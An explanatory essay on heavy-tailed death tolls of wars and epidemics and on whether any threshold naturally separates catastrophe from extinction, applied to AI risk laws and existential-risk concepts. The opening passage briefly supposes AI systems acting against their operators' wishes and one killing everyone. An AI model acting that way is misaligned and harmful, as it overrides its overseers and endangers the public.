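# Is There a Natural Line Between Catastrophe and Extinction? Heavy-Tailed Severity and AI Risk

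## The lines that are drawn and the argument against them

Research on catastrophic risk covers events that could kill very large numbers of people. Its older subjects are wars, epidemics and natural disasters. A newer one is artificial intelligence (AI), which people might misuse to make weapons and which might also cause harm by acting against its operators' wishes. Researchers and lawmakers tend to sort such events by size, and most draw a line above which an event counts as "catastrophic" or "existential" and different rules or priorities apply. They disagree about where the line belongs, and some doubt that any line corresponds to a real division.

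In one imaginary event, an attacker uses an AI system to plan the poisoning of a town's water, and 60 people die. In a second, a terrorist group uses an AI system to design a virus that kills 60 million people. In a third, an AI system kills everyone. Most people would say that the third event differs in kind from the first, but it is much harder to say where between them the difference begins. Measured by deaths, the virus is a million times worse than the poisoning, while the death of all 8.3 billion people now alive is only about 140 times worse than the virus.

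### Cut points in use

A cut point is a size of harm at which a rule or theory begins to treat harm differently. The cut points in use are very far apart.

- **A count of deaths in a statute.** Under California's Senate Bill 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, a "catastrophic risk" from an advanced AI model begins where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage to property.
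- **A count of deaths in the research literature.** Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković proposed 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage as the start of a global catastrophe, according to the review *Extinction of the human species*.
- **A tenth of the population.** Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call an AI risk catastrophic when it affects roughly 10% of the people in the world and humanity can still recover from it.
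- **Extinction.** The grantmaker Open Philanthropy has separated "Level 1" events, which kill hundreds of millions, from "Level 2" events, which kill everyone, while granting that some events do not sort neatly.
- **Existential catastrophe.** This category covers extinction and also any other event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential, so it has no fixed death toll: a worldwide dictatorship that never ended might qualify without a massacre.

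The poisoned water supply would barely exceed California's threshold. It would not have met the threshold in an earlier draft, which was more than 100 people, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. New York's legislators similarly lowered the threshold in their own AI law, the RAISE Act, from 100 or more people to more than 50, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

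### Severity and how to picture it

Severity means the size of a harmful event, measured here in deaths. This measure leaves out other harms, such as injuries, lost property and the suffering of survivors, and deaths themselves are hard to count. Lewis Fry Richardson, the British meteorologist who began the statistical study of war in the 1940s, excluded deaths from the famine and disease that accompany wars because he could not disentangle their causes.

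Richardson also wanted to compare very small and very large conflicts, so he borrowed the idea of magnitude from astronomy, as Brian Hayes explains in *Statistics of Deadly Quarrels* (American Scientist, 2002). A conflict's magnitude is the base-10 logarithm of its deaths. A murder with one victim has magnitude 0, a massacre of 100 people has magnitude 2, and a war with a million dead has magnitude 6. The scale was attractive partly because historians seldom know a death toll precisely but can usually estimate its magnitude to within half a unit. A war listed at magnitude 6 might therefore have killed anywhere from 320,000 to 3.2 million people.

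On this logarithmic scale the three imaginary events have magnitudes of about 1.8, 7.8 and 9.9, so the virus that kills 60 million people is much closer to the death of everyone than to the poisoned water supply. On an ordinary scale of deaths it is much closer to the poisoned water supply, because 60 million is less than 1% of humanity. Both scales are accurate, so whether the virus seems to belong with one event or the other may depend more on the choice of scale than on the events themselves.

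A severity distribution describes how likely different severities are once an event of a given type has happened. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) treats this separately from how often events happen. A new war between states began every 1.91 years on average between 1823 and 2003, and the severity distribution gives the chance that a war that has begun will be large.

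A survival curve is the clearest way to draw such a distribution. For each severity x, it gives the chance that an event is at least that severe, written S(x) = P(X ≥ x), where X is the severity of an event picked at random. The curve starts at 100% and never rises as x grows. Clauset's data set of 95 wars is a small example. It measures severity in battle deaths and includes only conflicts with at least 1,000.

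| Severity x (battle deaths) | Wars at least this severe | Share of all 95 wars |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95 | 100% |
| 7,061 | 51 | 54% |
| 26,625 | 24 | 25% |
| 16,634,907 (Second World War) | 1 | 1% |

*Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) reports a median of about 7,900 battle deaths per war in the same data. The largest war killed about 2,000 times as many people in battle. If adult heights varied as much, the tallest person would be more than three kilometres tall.

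A distribution has a heavy tail if very large events are far more likely than they would be under a bell curve or an exponential. The best-known example is the power law, in which the chance of exceeding x is proportional to x raised to the power minus a. The number a is the tail exponent, and a smaller a means a heavier tail. Clauset fitted a power law to the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths and found a = 0.53. (He reports 1.53, the exponent of the probability density, which is larger by one.) A tenfold increase in severity therefore multiplies the chance by about 0.3 anywhere on the fitted part of the curve. Starting from the 54% in the table, the fit predicts that about 27% of wars reach 26,625 battle deaths and 0.9% reach the size of the Second World War. Both predictions are close to the recorded shares, and the formula contains no special severity that separates ordinary wars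 from catastrophes.

### The argument

The case against drawing lines starts from that last observation. It runs as follows.

1. In the hazards with a long historical record, such as wars and epidemics, severities form a continuous, heavy-tailed distribution.
2. Harm from AI would follow a distribution of the same kind.
3. The badness of an event rises with its severity, without a jump at any point.
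4. So no cut point is privileged. Fifty deaths, a tenth of the population and extinction are all places where someone has chosen to divide a continuous range.
5. So a policy or a moral theory should weight harm smoothly by severity, and should not treat harm differently on either side of a line.

Premise (1) is a claim about the historical record. Besides the wars, its supporters can cite epidemics. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb studied those of the past 2,500 years in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) and concluded that their death tolls are extremely heavy-tailed.

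Premise (2) extends the pattern to AI, which has no such record. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, gives a theoretical reason to expect it. In Perrier's models, a quantity that controls an AI system fluctuates randomly near a critical threshold, and under certain conditions the resulting sudden jumps are accompanied by heavy-tailed damage. Perrier adds that the distribution of harm cannot be inferred from the distribution of an AI system's parameters alone. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on methods for analysing AI risk, requires analysts to specify the distribution of losses before they can calculate anything, and its simplest example is an exponential, which has a thin tail.

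Premise (3) is a different kind of claim because it concerns value, so data on deaths could not establish or refute it. It allows badness to rise quickly or slowly with severity, and excludes only a sudden jump, such as a large extra loss that comes with the last death but not with any earlier one.

The conclusion in (4) needs all three premises because a line might be privileged in two ways. Events might fall into two groups with few or none in between, which premises (1) and (2) rule out. Or severity might vary without a gap while importance changes abruptly at some point, which premise (3) rules out. Step (5) then replaces the line with a severity weighting, a function that assigns an importance to each severity. The simplest one counts every death equally, so the virus with 60 million victims gets a million times the weight of the poisoned water supply.

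### A break in the distribution and a break in value

Premises (1) and (3) are independent, but they are easy to confuse because people use the same words for both. Someone who calls extinction "a different kind of event" may mean either that it comes about differently or that it matters differently.

A break in the distribution would show on the survival curve. If events of some type killed either a few dozen people or more than 100 million, the curve would be flat between those figures because no event would fall there. If many of the possible events killed everyone, the curve would drop vertically at the size of the human population, where it has to end anyway. Statisticians call such a concentration of probability on one outcome a point mass.

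A break in value would appear on a different graph, with severity along the bottom and badness up the side. Suppose that N people are alive and that each death counts as one unit of loss. Then x deaths have badness x, and the graph is a straight line. Now suppose that extinction also destroys humanity's whole future, worth F units. The death of everyone then has badness N + F, but if a few people survive and rebuild, the badness is only about N. The graph therefore jumps at its right-hand end, and the size of the jump does not depend on the shape of the survival curve.

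Even when severity is distributed smoothly, the value of outcomes can change abruptly. Spring night temperatures in an orchard vary continuously, with many nights half a degree above freezing and many half a degree below. But a hard frost kills the blossom, so a fruit grower can treat one particular temperature as a line without being wrong about how temperatures are distributed.

A distribution can also have a gap where there is no jump in badness. For example, an engineered virus might either fail to spread and kill 30 laboratory workers or spread round the world and kill at least 100 million people, with no outcomes in between. Someone who counts every death equally would find no jump in badness anywhere in that range. A threshold placed in the gap would be easy to apply, since no borderline cases would arise, but the gap would not make the larger outcome any worse than its death toll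 implies.

Because premises (2) and (3) are independent, a critic can reject either one without rejecting the other. Someone who thinks that extinction destroys a vast future can accept all the statistical findings about war, apply them fully to AI, and still reject premise (3), the claim that badness rises smoothly. Someone who thinks that AI disasters would be either small or total rejects premise (2) but may accept premise (3).

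### Who relies on an existential line, and who objects

Bostrom, a philosopher, drew the standard line between existential risks and other risks. His *Existential Risks* (2002) sorts dangers by scope, meaning how many people are at risk, and by intensity, meaning how badly each of them would suffer. He distinguishes "six qualitatively distinct types of risks", so he is claiming that they differ in kind and not only in amount. He later recommended a rule of thumb called Maxipok: when acting for the good of all, maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", defined as any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Grey and Segerie apply the line to AI. They describe the harms as a spectrum but set existential risks apart because humanity could not recover from them and so could not learn from the mistake.

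Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, also bases a definition on the badness of premature extinction, which she uses as the standard for judging other disasters. She warns that this standard is controversial because, on some theories about the value of future people, premature extinction would not be enormously bad, and on some it might not be bad at all.

In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), William MacAskill and Guive Assadi make the most direct objection. They point out that Bostrom himself considered his concept most useful if likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, and less useful if they vary continuously. MacAskill and Assadi call the sharp division Dichotomy and argue that the case for it is weak. The break they dispute is in the value of whole futures, which depends on more than the death toll, since futures in which nobody dies early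 can still differ greatly in how well they go. One reader, commenting on their related forum post *Against Maxipok*, replied that Maxipok may be worth keeping as a heuristic even if its strong form is false.

Other critics come from the study of climate change. In *Existential Change*, Beard and Kemp (2024) call existential risk "too vague and arbitrary a concept" to settle whether climate change is an existential risk. They also write that a threat to humanity's existence "is not a binary matter", but they mean that such threats can be more or less likely. This point is about probability and doesn't address whether severity varies smoothly. Kemp (2023) likewise finds the existing definitions of "existential" useless for assessing catastrophic risk.

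Most of these critics draw lines of their own. Beard and Kemp would keep extinction as a category, alongside the collapse of industrial society. In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Kemp, Xu and colleagues set one threshold at the loss of 10% of the world's population, which has precedents, and another at 25%, which has none. They describe both thresholds as heuristics that are partly arbitrary. MacAskill and Assadi propose that people who care about the long-term future attend to "grand challenges", and they count an event as one if the decisions surrounding it change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1%.

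## Heavy tails and where the expected deaths lie

The formula for a power law needs a minimum severity m, below which it does not apply, as well as the tail exponent a. For any severity x above m,

P(X > x) = (x/m)^(−a)

In Clauset's fit for wars, m is 7,061 battle deaths and a is 0.53, so the factor of about 0.3 for each tenfold step is 10^(−0.53). Terrorist attacks have a thinner tail. For attacks with at least 12 deaths, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, found a value equivalent to a = 1.4, which implies that only about one such attack in 25 exceeds ten times the minimum.

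The figure they print is 2.4, because they report the exponent of the probability density. The density p(x) measures how much probability lies close to x, per unit of severity. It is the steepness of the survival curve, and differentiating a power of x lowers the power by one:

p(x) = (a/m) · (x/m)^(−(a+1))

The density exponent is therefore always a + 1, but papers differ in which exponent they call α. Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, uses α for the density exponent, while the economist Robin Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, uses it for the tail exponent and so gives terrorism a power of 1.4. Both conventions are correct, but anyone comparing numbers between the two papers has to check which one is in use.

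### Expected deaths, band by band

The expected deaths from a class of events are the deaths they cause multiplied by their probability. Under a power law with tail exponent a, wars that kill between 10 million and 100 million people are 10^(−a) times as common as wars that kill between 1 million and 10 million, and each is about ten times as deadly. Each tenfold band therefore accounts for 10^(1−a) times the expected deaths of the band below.

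The exact calculation gives the same answer. The expected deaths in a band that runs from b to 10b are the integral of x · p(x) over that band, which for any a other than 1 comes to

[a · m^a / (1 − a)] × (10^(1−a) − 1) × b^(1−a)

Only the last factor depends on the band's position. Moving up one band replaces b with 10b, which multiplies the whole expression by 10^(1−a).

With a = 0.53, the multiplier is 10^0.47, or about 3, so expected deaths roughly triple with each step up. With a = 1.4, it is 10^(−0.4), or about 0.4, so expected deaths fall by more than half. The dividing value is a = 1, where expected deaths are the same in every band. Hanson illustrates this case with earthquake energy. Quakes with energy between E/2 and E are twice as common as those between E and 2E, but each releases half as much, so the two groups release equal totals.

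Mistaking Clauset's published 1.53 for a tail exponent gives a multiplier of 10^(−0.53), about 0.3, which would mean that small wars account for most of the expected deaths. The correct multiplier is about 3, so large wars account for most of them. The same mistake would put the chance that a war above the minimum reaches the size of the Second World War at about 1 in 144,000, when the fit gives 1 in 61.

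The next table applies both exponents to a range from 7,061 to 8 billion deaths. Each row covers one tenfold band, except the bottom row, which covers about two. The last column applies the terrorism exponent to the same range only for comparison.

| Deaths | Share of wars, a = 0.53 | Share of expected deaths, a = 0.53 | Share of expected deaths, a = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 million to 8 billion | 0.15% | 66% | 0.6% |
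| 80 million to 800 million | 0.5% | 22% | 1.4% |
| 8 million to 80 million | 1.7% | 8% | 4% |
| 800,000 to 8 million | 6% | 3% | 9% |
| 7,061 to 800,000 | 92% | 1% | 85% |

With a = 0.53, about two thirds of the expected deaths come from wars that kill more than 800 million people, although only about one war in 700 would be that large. No war in the record comes near that size. The two-thirds figure assumes that the power law holds up to the population ceiling, which is about 500 times the battle deaths of the Second World War. It also leaves out the 0.06% of wars that would kill more than 8 billion people under the formula.

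The result also depends on how one measures severity. Hanson lists earthquakes with an exponent of 1 for energy but only 0.41 for deaths. Every band therefore contributes equally to total energy, but each contributes almost four times as many deaths as the band below. Hanson notes that exponents tend to be lower for deaths than for economic loss, and lower for economic loss than for energy. One possible explanation is that large shocks also break down the social systems that keep people alive, though Hanson doesn't claim that the exponents prove it.

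### No characteristic size

Physicists call a power law scale-free because multiplying every severity x by a factor b changes the density only by a constant factor: p(bx) = g(b) · p(x), where g(b) depends on b but not on x. In Newman's example, if 2-kilobyte files are a quarter as common as 1-kilobyte files, then 2-megabyte files are a quarter as common as 1-megabyte files. He also proves that the power law is the only distribution with this property.

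For wars, the property means that the chance of the death toll growing tenfold does not depend on how many people have already died. It is 0.3 from 10,000 deaths to 100,000, and also from 10 million to 100 million. An exponential distribution behaves differently because it has a typical size. If that size were 10,000 deaths, the chance of going from 10,000 to 100,000 would be about 1 in 8,000, and the chance of going from 10 million to 100 million would be practically zero.

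The main statistical argument against cut points is that, in a power law, the odds of an event growing by a given factor are the same at every size. If a line at 50 deaths or at 10 million marked a change in the kind of event, we would expect those odds to change there. Taleb (2020) states this idea in a section title of *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*: "There is no defined 'collapse', 'disaster', or 'success' under fat tails".

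Still, the property only suggests that no size is special, and it holds only over the limited range where the curve follows the power law. Below 7,061 deaths the curve for wars bends, which Clauset thinks may mean that smaller wars arise somewhat differently. The way events grow can also depend on their size. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* treats each year's battle deaths as the previous year's multiplied by an escalation factor. In the data since 1946, a tenfold or even hundredfold rise from one year to the next was about as likely as a fall of the same proportion. But civil wars with more than about 500 battle deaths in a year tended to de-escalate the next year, and very large civil wars are correspondingly rare. Wars between states showed a persistent risk of further escalation. A process that multiplies regardless of size tends to produce a scale-free distribution, while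 one that slows at a particular size gives the distribution a scale.

### Infinite means and misleading averages

The mean severity is the sum of the expected deaths in all the bands. When a is greater than 1, each band adds less than the one before, and the sum converges to m · a/(a − 1). For a = 1.4, that is 3.5 times the minimum. When a is 1 or less, each band adds at least as much as the one before, so the sum grows without limit and the mean is infinite.

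Any list of real wars has a finite average, because it has a finite number of entries, each of them finite. Newman explains that the averages of different samples from a distribution with an infinite mean differ enormously, because a sample occasionally includes a gigantic event. The average of one sample is therefore a poor guide to the average of the next.

The largest of n events typically has a severity near m · n^(1/a), the level that one event in n exceeds. For the 51 wars in the tail of Clauset's data, this gives about 12 million battle deaths, reasonably close to the 16.6 million of the Second World War. In a record ten times as long, the largest war would typically be 77 times as deadly. A longer record therefore tends to raise the average, whereas for most quantities it would only make the average more precise.

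A war cannot kill more people than exist, so the true mean number of deaths is finite. But when a is below 1, the mean depends largely on where this ceiling is set. If no war could be deadlier than the Second World War, the fitted curve would give a mean of about 300,000 battle deaths per war. With a ceiling of 8 billion, the mean is about 5.6 million. Past wars fit both ceilings almost equally well. An insurer or defence ministry that used the historical average to estimate deaths in the next war would in effect be assuming that no future war could be deadlier than the worst so far.

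Averages can mislead even when the mean is finite. Clauset imagines that the heights of Americans follow a power law with their real average of 1.7 metres. About 180 million people would be only 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone who measured people one at a time and kept a running average would meet long stretches of tiny people before the average jumped. In a record of wars, a long run of small wars looks like a trend towards peace, whether or not the underlying risk has changed.

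### Per death and per tenfold band

Two graphs of the same power law can slope in opposite directions. The first shows expected deaths per one-death increase in severity, x · p(x), which is proportional to x^(−a) and falls for every positive a. The second shows expected deaths per tenfold band of severity, which is proportional to x^(1−a) and rises whenever a is below 1.

With a = 0.53 again, wars that kill between 10,000 and 20,000 people contribute about 32 times as many expected deaths as wars that kill between 10 million and 10,010,000. Both ranges are 10,000 deaths wide. If each range instead spans a factor of ten, wars that kill 10 million to 100 million people contribute about 26 times as many expected deaths as wars that kill 10,000 to 100,000. The result reverses only because the upper range is now a thousand times as wide as the lower one.

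The distinction matters because people have used the falling curve to argue about priorities. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Saving lives in normal times is better to improve the longterm future*, assumes that the ratio of the population at the start of a year to the population at its end follows a power law, and compares the "expected value density" of saving lives at different levels of loss. A density describes one particular severity, such as the value of being able to save a life in a year when a tenth of humanity dies, so it cannot show that large catastrophes contribute little to the total. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* works with totals, and finds that 98.8% of expected conflict deaths, as a share of the population, come from years when conflict kills at least 0.01% of humanity, or about 830,000 people at today's population.

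Whether a density rises or falls also depends partly on whether the horizontal axis shows deaths or their logarithm. The total number of expected deaths between two stated severities is the same on any axis, so claims about where the expected deaths lie are comparable only when they give such totals.

### Rival distributions

A straight stretch on logarithmic axes may not come from a power law, because three other distributions also look nearly straight over a limited range. Each bends differently further out.

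| Distribution | Density is proportional to | Chance of growing another tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | x^(−(a+1)) | The same at every size |
| Lognormal | (1/x) · exp(−(ln x − μ)²/2σ²) | Shrinks gradually as size grows |
| Power law with exponential cut-off | x^(−(a+1)) · e^(−x/c) | Steady well below c, then collapses |
| Generalised Pareto | (1 + ξ(x − u)/s)^(−1/ξ − 1) | Settles to a constant if ξ is positive; reaches zero if ξ is negative |

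In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of severity follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Its tail is heavy, but its mean is always finite, and expected deaths per band rise to a peak and then fall. The generalised Pareto distribution describes events above a chosen threshold u, with a spread s and a shape ξ. A positive ξ gives a power-law tail with a = 1/ξ, zero gives an exponential tail, and a negative ξ gives severity a maximum. A statistician can therefore fit it without deciding in advance whether severity has a maximum.

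The data on past wars can't rule out an exponential cut-off that would make the largest wars far less likely. Suppose that wars follow Clauset's power law with a cut-off at c = 100 million deaths. Among 51 wars, the expected number at least as large as the Second World War drops from about 0.8 to about 0.4. The record contains one, which is too few to tell the two curves apart. At 8 billion deaths, however, the cut-off lowers the density by a factor of about 10^35. The band with the most expected deaths then runs from roughly 12 million to 120 million, whereas under the pure power law it was the band just below the ceiling. The cut-off also reintroduces a characteristic size, because the curve has a different shape well below 100 million deaths than well above it. Whether severity has a natural scale can therefore depend on a part of the curve where there are no observations.

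### Testing a fit

For a long time, the usual way to estimate a power law's exponent was to plot the data on logarithmic axes and draw a straight line through the points. This method works badly. Newman generated a million numbers from a power law with a density exponent of 2.5, fitted a line to the histogram by least squares, and got 2.26 with an estimated error of only 0.02. Clauset and colleagues set out a procedure to replace this method.

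Real distributions seldom follow a power law throughout, so the first step is to choose a minimum severity m above which to fit one. Charpentier and Flachaire (2019), in *Pareto models for risk management*, warn that m may be very large. Setting m too low includes events that don't follow the power law, which biases the exponent, while setting it too high discards good data. Clauset and colleagues try each possible value and keep the one that gives the smallest maximum gap between the fitted and observed curves.

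The exponent then comes from maximum likelihood, which picks the value that makes the observed severities most probable. For n events with severities x₁ to xₙ above the minimum,

a = n / [ln(x₁/m) + ln(x₂/m) + … + ln(xₙ/m)]

with a standard error of about a/√n. For 51 wars and a = 0.53 the error is 0.07. It covers only chance variation in the sample, and takes no account of wrong death tolls or of the possibility that a power law is the wrong model.

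To check that possibility, the analyst generates thousands of artificial data sets from the fitted power law and measures how far each one is from its own best-fitting power law. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if 10% or fewer of the artificial sets fit worse than the real data. Clauset's war data pass easily, since 78% of the artificial sets fit worse. But the test is too lenient on small samples, because in simulations with 100 or fewer observations, data from lognormal and even exponential distributions usually passed.

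The last step compares the power law directly with alternative distributions. It tests which one makes the observed data more probable and whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. Clauset and colleagues applied the full procedure to 24 data sets that other researchers had described as power laws. Seventeen were compatible with one, but the power law fitted well and every alternative failed in only one data set, the frequencies of words in *Moby Dick*. For wars, measured by battle deaths relative to the population of the countries involved, they could rule out an exponential. The lognormal fitted slightly better than the power law, by a margin well within chance. They could not separate the two for terrorism either. They add that formulas that agree over the observed range may give enormously different estimates when extended to rarer and larger events.

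Most studies of war skip this comparison. *How bad could a war get*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reviews six papers and a book that fit power laws to battle deaths, and finds that only two of the seven tested any alternative. Their density exponents run from 1.35 to 1.74, with a mean of 1.60. These correspond to tail exponents of 0.35 to 0.74, so every estimate implies that expected deaths grow with each tenfold band, by a factor of between 1.8 and 4.5. The evidence for a heavy tail and for growth in expected deaths across the observed range is much stronger than the evidence that this growth continues up to 8 billion deaths.

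### What a low exponent does to priorities

Someone who rejects every cut point and simply counts deaths will end up more concerned about extreme events if the exponent is low. Two thirds of the expected deaths lie in the top row of the table, which covers wars that kill at least a tenth of humanity. Grey and Segerie's threshold classes these same wars as catastrophic. Counting deaths therefore singles them out without any threshold, as long as the power law continues that far. Hanson concludes that anyone willing to spend money on preventing small wars or earthquakes should be willing to spend far more on preventing the very largest.

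An exponent above 1 shifts the expected deaths toward smaller events. With a = 1.4, six sevenths of the expected deaths in the table fall in the bottom row. This power law is just as smooth and scale-free, so the argument against lines applies to it equally well. The absence of a natural line therefore doesn't by itself determine which events deserve the most attention. That depends on the exponent, on how far up the power law holds, and on what it costs to prevent events of each size.

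Concern for the largest events is also different from concern for extinction. Hanson points out that someone who cares only about the expected number of deaths would see little difference between a disaster that killed 99% of people and one that killed 99.9%. For disasters with a low exponent, that person would worry most about events that kill roughly half of humanity, and their worry would drop quickly for deadlier events. Hanson thinks extinction deserves special concern because it would mean the loss of all future generations, which a count of the dead doesn't include.

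## The evidence from wars and epidemics

Richardson claimed that the severities of wars from 1820 to 1945 followed a power law, and that a new war was equally likely to begin in any year, however long the peace had lasted. Statisticians call this second pattern a Poisson process. He believed that the same rules covered every deadly quarrel from murders to world wars, and in his model neither rule changes over time. His data were thin and his methods were crude by modern standards, so later researchers have repeated the work with better data and methods.

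### Richardson's rules and the long peace

Clauset tested both claims on his 95 interstate wars. The severities of the 51 largest wars easily passed the test for a power law. The intervals between wars narrowly passed the test for a Poisson process, with 13% of simulated records fitting worse than the real one, when at least 10% was needed to pass.

Combining the two rules, Clauset puts the chance of at least one war as deadly as the Second World War at 43% per century and the average wait for one at 161 years. The single best-fitting curve would give about 37% per century. Clauset's figure is higher because it averages over many curves, each fitted to a resampled version of the record, and some of those have heavier tails.

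The forecast holds only if the process that produces wars has stayed the same since 1945, which many scholars doubt. Wars in the top quarter of the record, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, began about every 2.7 years between 1914 and 1939 but only about every 12.8 years between 1940 and 2003, a period researchers call the long peace. To test whether chance alone could produce this contrast, Clauset simulated many histories, keeping the starting dates of all 95 wars and drawing each war's death toll at random from the historical list. Of the simulated histories, 62% contained a period at least as long and as peaceful as the long peace, and 11% contained one as violent as 1914 to 1939.

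This is only weak evidence that nothing has changed. Large wars are so rare that the post-war pattern would have to last about 100 more years before anyone could distinguish it statistically from a run of good luck. Clauset can therefore rule out a dramatic fall in the danger of large wars since 1945, but not a moderate one.

The severity curve pools wars fought with muskets and wars fought with missiles. Clauset calls it a mystery that the number and size of wars stayed so steady while population, weapons and the number of states changed so much. One possible explanation he considers is coincidence, with Europe becoming more peaceful while wars became more common in Africa, the Middle East and South-East Asia. If so, the single smooth curve combines several regional curves, and its shape could change if the mix of wars across regions changed.

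### Counting deaths or shares of humanity

Some researchers divide each war's deaths by the world population at the time, and they tend to find that war has declined. World population grew roughly sixfold between 1823 and 2003, so a war that killed a million people in 1823 killed about six times as large a share of humanity as one that killed a million in 2003. Even if wars kept killing the same number of people, dividing by population would produce a steady downward trend.

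Clauset objects that dividing deaths by world population assumes every person alive contributes equally to the violence of every war, so that doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen proportionally bloodier. He sees little evidence that conflicts grow in step with population, but he accepts that shares are useful for other purposes. They can be used to describe the danger to an average person and, because the world's population has changed, to compare how close past events came to killing everyone.

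Measuring deaths as a share of world population instead of as a raw total makes a large difference for ancient events. Cirillo and Taleb estimate in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* that the Antonine Plague, which struck the Roman Empire between 165 and 180, killed about 7.5 million people. That was 3.7% of everyone then alive, equivalent to about 283 million people in 2020. The plague ranks above the Second World War by share of population, although it killed fewer people.

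### Rival fits to the war data

Published tail exponents for war range from 0.35 to 0.74, a difference that greatly changes the expected share of extremely deadly wars. With an exponent of 0.35, one in 11 wars above the minimum severity would be at least a thousand times as deadly as that minimum, compared with one in 166 for an exponent of 0.74.

The lognormal fitted the war data as well as the power law did when Clauset, Shalizi and Newman compared the two. In 2004 Claudio Cioffi-Revilla and Manus Midlarsky also found some direct evidence of a bend. They fitted the 13 largest international wars separately, got a significantly different exponent from the one for the whole record, and concluded that enormous wars are rarer than a power law implies. A true power law has the same exponent everywhere above its minimum, so a different exponent for the largest wars would count against it, though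 13 wars are very few to fit a curve to.

### How wars become large

Since the fitted curves can't settle the matter, it helps to know why some wars are so much larger than others. According to *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, by Clauset, Barbara Walter, Lars-Erik Cederman and Kristian Skrede Gleditsch, a war can become that large by beginning with intense fighting, lasting a long time, or intensifying as it goes on.

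How long a conflict lasts explains only about 15% of the variation in severity across the conflicts in the study. For example, by 2008 the Ethiopian government had been fighting the Oromo Liberation Front for 25 years, with about 650 battle deaths in total, while the Chinese civil war killed more than a million people in battle in the four years after 1946.

In their model, each year's battle deaths x are the previous year's multiplied by an escalation factor λ:

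xₜ₊₁ = λₜ · xₜ

A war's severity is the sum of its yearly tolls. If a war kills 1,000 people in its first year and the next three factors are 3, 10 and 0.5, the yearly tolls are 1,000, 3,000, 30,000 and 15,000, for a total of 49,000. If the second factor were 1 instead of 10, the total would be 8,500, because each factor also multiplies the toll of every later year.

The researchers measured the factors from yearly estimates of battle deaths between 1946 and 2008, covering 299 civil wars and 22 other wars, mostly between states. The civil wars yielded 1,415 factors. In 44% of cases the estimate did not change from one year to the next, largely because the database often spreads the total for a period evenly over its years. In each further year of a conflict, the fighting had about a 10% chance of roughly doubling and about a 1% chance of growing tenfold or more. Falls of the same proportion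 were no more common, which is surprising because a standard theory of how wars end holds that fighting reveals which side is stronger and so makes a settlement easier. If that were the only effect, falls should outnumber rises.

The team then simulated civil wars by drawing a duration, a first-year toll and a series of escalation factors at random from the historical data. The sizes of the simulated wars closely matched the real distribution. When the team left out escalation and multiplied the first-year toll by the duration, the simulation produced too few wars with between 1,000 and 100,000 deaths.

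The match for civil wars depended on letting the factors vary with the current intensity of fighting. Small conflicts tended to grow in the data, partly because a conflict that falls below 25 deaths in a year drops out. Large civil wars tended to shrink, which this cutoff does not explain. The researchers suggest several possible reasons. A civil war draws on the population of a single country, and rebels are usually less able than governments to tax and conscript. Fatigue or international pressure may also build as a war grows. Wars between states can exceed some of these limits, because governments can mobilise whole economies and alliances can bring in more countries, as they did in 1914.

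The account of interstate wars rests on weaker evidence. The data contain only 97 escalation factors from 18 such wars, all far smaller than either world war. The researchers saw no tendency for large interstate wars to shrink, but they could easily have missed one in a sample this small. To reproduce the sizes of the 95 wars since 1823, they also had to multiply the first-year tolls of civil wars by 20, and they got the best match when they applied two escalation factors per year instead of one. The exercise shows that a model without any tendency for large wars to shrink can generate wars on the scale of the historical record, but it doesn't rule out such a tendency at larger sizes.

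Growth by multiplication can produce either a lognormal or a power-law tail, depending on when wars stop, so it also gives no reason to prefer the power law. If every war grew by a random factor at each step and lasted the same large number of steps, the logarithm of its final size would be a sum of many random terms. That sum would roughly follow a bell curve, so the sizes would be roughly lognormal. If wars had a constant chance of ending at each step, a few would keep growing for much longer than the rest, and the sizes would have a power-law tail. Real wars fall somewhere between these two idealised cases.

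*Patterns in Conflict Dynamics in Yemen and Syria* (2026) fits only power laws to the two wars because its theoretical model predicts them. In that model, groups of fighters repeatedly merge and break apart, which leads to an approximate power law for the deaths in each attack or battle. The study states that it does not test whether another distribution would fit better. Its exponents may be useful for comparing the two conflicts, but they are not evidence that the power law is correct.

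### Epidemics

The best-known claim about epidemics comes from Cirillo and Taleb's *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, which uses a list of 72 epidemics that each killed at least 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19. The median toll is 76,000 and the mean is 4.9 million, so a few very large epidemics account for most of the deaths. For the 25 epidemics with more than about 200,000 deaths, the paper reports a shape parameter ξ of 1.62, which corresponds to a tail exponent of about 0.62. The analysis first transforms the data to account for the finite size of the human population, but this barely changes the figures for any epidemic that has happened.

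An exponent of 0.62 would put epidemics close to wars, with expected deaths more than doubling from each tenfold band to the next. But the estimate is imprecise. The standard error of ξ is 0.52, which gives a 95% range of about 0.6 to 2.6, or a tail exponent between 0.4 and 1.7. If the exponent is above 1, expected deaths fall from each band to the next. Cirillo and Taleb also randomly altered every death toll by up to 20% in 10,000 trials, and ξ stayed consistently above 1. This suggests that modest errors in the tolls don't change the result, but it doesn't address the small sample or epidemics missing from the list.

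Many epidemics are missing from the list. Álvaro Corral's *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020) points out that it contains only one epidemic between 735 and 1485, the Black Death, but about one every two years after 2000. Corral attributes the difference mainly to gaps in the records. A history of epidemics in Spain alone includes ten that each killed more than 10,000 people and are not on the list. Small epidemics are more likely to be forgotten, and their absence makes the tail look heavier than it is.

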